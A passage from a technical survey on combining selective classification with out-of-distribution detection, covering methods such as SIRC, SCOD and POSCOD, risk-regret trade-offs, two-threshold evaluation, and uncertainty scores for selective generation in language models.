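| SIRC | 54.0% | 30.1% |

ViM adds a "residual" to the energy score, which measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of the training data. Like energy, it rejected more OOD images than confidence did but accepted many more misclassified ID images. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, energy was a better OOD detector than confidence by the usual test, but it was no better at separating those photographs from correctly classified ID images (an AUROC of 94.1% against 94.2%). Energy's advantage came from scoring misclassified ID images as more familiar, which makes a system less likely to reject them when it should.

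Energy was also worse than confidence at finding mistakes on three of the four video datasets tested in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's own method, keeps a softmax score $S_1$ and adjusts it with a second score $S_2$ that is lower for OOD inputs:

$$C = -\,(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\,\big(1+e^{-(S_2-a)/\sigma}\big), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma$$

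Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on ID data, and $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$. For an input with an average $S_2$, the last bracket is 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on $S_1$. When $S_2$ is six standard deviations below average, the bracket is 21. If $S_1$ is confidence, a prediction at 0.99 on such an input gets the same score as a prediction at 0.80 on an input with an average $S_2$. The version in the table combines entropy with the residual.

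The best method still depends on the mixture of inputs. Plain confidence did best when mistakes on ID images accounted for most of the total penalty, and the other scores improved relative to it as OOD images became more common or carried a larger penalty.

### The best combined rule

SIRC's formula is a heuristic. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the rule that would be best if the true probabilities were known. They require the system to accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs and, subject to that, minimise

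$$(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{error rate on accepted ID inputs}) + \alpha\cdot(\text{share of OOD inputs accepted})$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, the relative cost of accepting OOD inputs. For $\alpha$ below 1, the best rule accepts the inputs with the lowest values of

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}$$

where $r(x)$ is the conditional risk. The best score for selective prediction and the best score for OOD detection therefore simply add up, with a weight that the user's requirements determine.

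The three groups of photographs from the earlier example show the effect of the weight. Clear photographs (A) make up 79% of ID inputs, ambiguous ones (B) 20% and rare-looking ones (C) 1%. Ninety percent of OOD inputs look like group C. The system must accept at least 80% of ID inputs.

| $\alpha$ | Scores of A, B, C | Inputs accepted | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
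| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.70, 72 | A and one in 20 of B | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.02, 0.50, 0.17 | A and C | 2.1% | 95% |

In the first row, the rule must pick some of group B at random to reach exactly 80%. With continuous scores, ties are rare, so a plain threshold is usually enough. The second row is right if OOD inputs are so rare or harmless that accepting them hardly matters. The formula does not contain the share of inputs that are OOD, which Franc and colleagues count as an advantage because that share is usually unknown. The user must still consider that share when choosing $\alpha$.

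*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) had already derived a rule of the same form, with a limit on the share of all inputs that the system may reject. The rule becomes Chow's rule when accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty, and a density-ratio rule when only OOD detection matters.

They also show how badly confidence alone can perform. Suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of showing a fox, 9% a cat and 1% a dog. A perfect classifier trained only on cats and dogs rescales the last two numbers to 90% and 10%, so it is 90% confident in "cat" when the chance of a cat is 9%. Rescaling discards the information needed to detect that the photograph probably shows neither animal.

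### Whether ID data are enough to learn the rule

The combined rule needs the density ratio, but ID data can be used to estimate only one of the two densities in it. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably get close to the best rule for every possible OOD distribution using ID data alone, except in the trivial case where it has only one selector to choose from. In the example, the best rule depends on whether the OOD inputs resemble group A or group C. The cat and dog photographs are compatible with both cases, and collecting more of them would not settle which one applies.

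The theorem implies that detectors trained on ID data rely on an assumption about OOD inputs, such as that these inputs lie far from the training data. The detectors can still be useful, but their performance depends on whether the assumption holds.

Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, avoids the problem by using unlabelled inputs recorded after deployment, which contain a mixture of ID and OOD data. It trains a second classifier to distinguish this mixture from the original ID data. If the two sets are the same size and half the mixture is OOD, an input that could only be ID has a one-in-three chance of coming from the mixture. A higher probability indicates that the input may be OOD, and a formula converts the probability into a density ratio. The share of OOD inputs in the mixture is unknown, so POSCOD estimates that too.

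The table gives the combined cost for an ImageNet classifier with $\alpha = 0.5$, averaged over all levels of ID acceptance and multiplied by 100. Lower values are better.

| Score | SSB-hard (near-OOD) | NINCO (near-OOD) | iNaturalist (far-OOD) | Textures (far-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| POSCOD's density ratio | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Both, combined by SIRC | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
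| Both, added with the optimal weight | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Adding the two scores roughly halved the loss compared with using the better one alone. But POSCOD's mixture contained other images from the same OOD collection as the test, an advantage that many detectors lack. When Franc and colleagues replaced its density ratio with existing detection scores, the sum improved much less over confidence alone and sometimes did worse than SIRC. The optimal weight assumes that the second term is a density ratio, but most detection scores have an arbitrary scale.

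### Weighting avoidable and unavoidable error

A system may also need to limit regret as well as risk. Paplhám and colleagues look for the rule that accepts the most inputs while keeping both the average risk and the average regret on accepted inputs below set limits. They prove that it accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \;\leq\; \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

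Here $A(x)$ is the unavoidable part of the risk and $E(x)$ is the regret. Because regret counts towards both limits, it never gets less weight than the unavoidable part. The rule ranks inputs by total risk at $\lambda = 1/2$ and by regret alone at $\lambda = 1$. In the three-group example, group B has an unavoidable error rate of 50% and no regret, while group C has 10% regret and no unavoidable error. The rule rejects group B first when $\lambda$ is below 0.83 and group C first when it is above.

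In principle, then, a method that estimates the two parts separately can serve every such trade-off. Paplhám and colleagues measured how close current methods come, using a "Pareto gap" that is 0 for the best possible trade-offs and 1 for a random ranking. On most of their datasets, risk and regret ranked the images so similarly that one accurate score would have been nearly enough. The rankings clearly differed on only two datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. On these, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates had a smaller gap than its better single estimate, but the median reduction across methods was only 4% and 9%, respectively. The remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28.

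Even these small gains are optimistic, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds on the test data. The theorem supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but current estimates of them are too inaccurate for the separation to help much.

### Testing two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose evaluating a classifier with two scores together. The system accepts an input only if its detection score and confidence score both pass their thresholds. Unlike the two-step rule, the system can then reject a familiar but ambiguous photograph.

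They summarise performance in two ways. DS-F1 combines the share of accepted inputs that the system labels correctly with the share of all ID inputs that it accepts and labels correctly, using the best pair of thresholds. DS-AURC averages the lowest possible error rate at each level of ID coverage, counting every accepted OOD input as an error. The table compares confidence alone with confidence plus KNN.

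| ID and OOD images | F1, confidence | F1, both | Average error rate, confidence | Average error rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 67.4% | 67.7% | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 57.0% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 70.6% | 70.6% | 24.1% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 79.1% | 79.1% | 9.8% | 7.9% |

The second score helped mainly on far-OOD images. It could not have made either metric worse, because the thresholds are chosen on the test data and the second score's threshold can always be set to accept everything. Tiny improvements are therefore weak evidence that the second score is useful.

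In a more realistic test, the thresholds were chosen using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then applied to handwritten digits. The F1 score was 24.4% with confidence alone, 24.9% with the ReAct detection score alone and 26.0% with both. Choosing the thresholds on the digits would have raised the F1 score with both to 31.9%. Using both scores still helped when the OOD data changed, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from using thresholds chosen on different data.

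Better training also helped more than adding a second score did. Li, Sha and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, uses stronger data augmentation and averages the network's weights, among other changes. On CIFAR-100, it raised F1 with confidence alone to 70.7% on near-OOD and 61.4% on far-OOD images. Some of that gain comes from higher accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, because ID images that the classifier mislabels don't count as correct.

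### When a language model should withhold its answer

The same decision arises when a language model summarises or translates text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, call it selective generation, in which the model returns outputs that are likely to be good and abstains on the rest. They expect OOD inputs to be especially harmful here because each token (a word or part of a word) the model predicts depends on the ones before it.

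The counterpart of a classifier's confidence is the likelihood of the output. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, describe a common baseline that adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens:

$$-\log p(s|x) = -\sum_i \log p(s_i\,|\,s_{<i},x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $s_i$ is the $i$th token of the output $s$. The total grows with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the total is 2.1 for 20 tokens and 4.2 for 40. Perplexity, the exponential of the average per token, is 1.11 at both lengths.

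The counterpart of feature distance is the distance between the model's embedding (internal vector representation) of the input and its embeddings of the training inputs. This distance and perplexity can disagree in both directions. A summariser trained on news might respond to a chat log by copying its first line, giving each token a probability of 0.99. The perplexity would be excellent, at 1.01, but the embedding distance could be large because the input is not a news article. For an ordinary article with many good summaries, the distance would be small, but any one summary would have a low likelihood.

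Neither score directly measures whether a summary is good. A model may summarise an unfamiliar kind of article well, so rejecting by distance alone discards good summaries, just as an OOD detector discards correct labels under covariate shift. Likelihood mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. If a model is split evenly between "The bank cut rates" and "Rates were cut by the bank", the entropy over sentences is 1 bit, although the meaning is certain. Semantic entropy, which Huang and colleagues also describe, is computed after grouping sentences with the same meaning, so it would be zero here.

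Users of commercial models often can't compute likelihoods or embedding distances, because the provider doesn't expose output probabilities or internal features. They can still sample several answers and check for agreement, although answers that agree can still be wrong.
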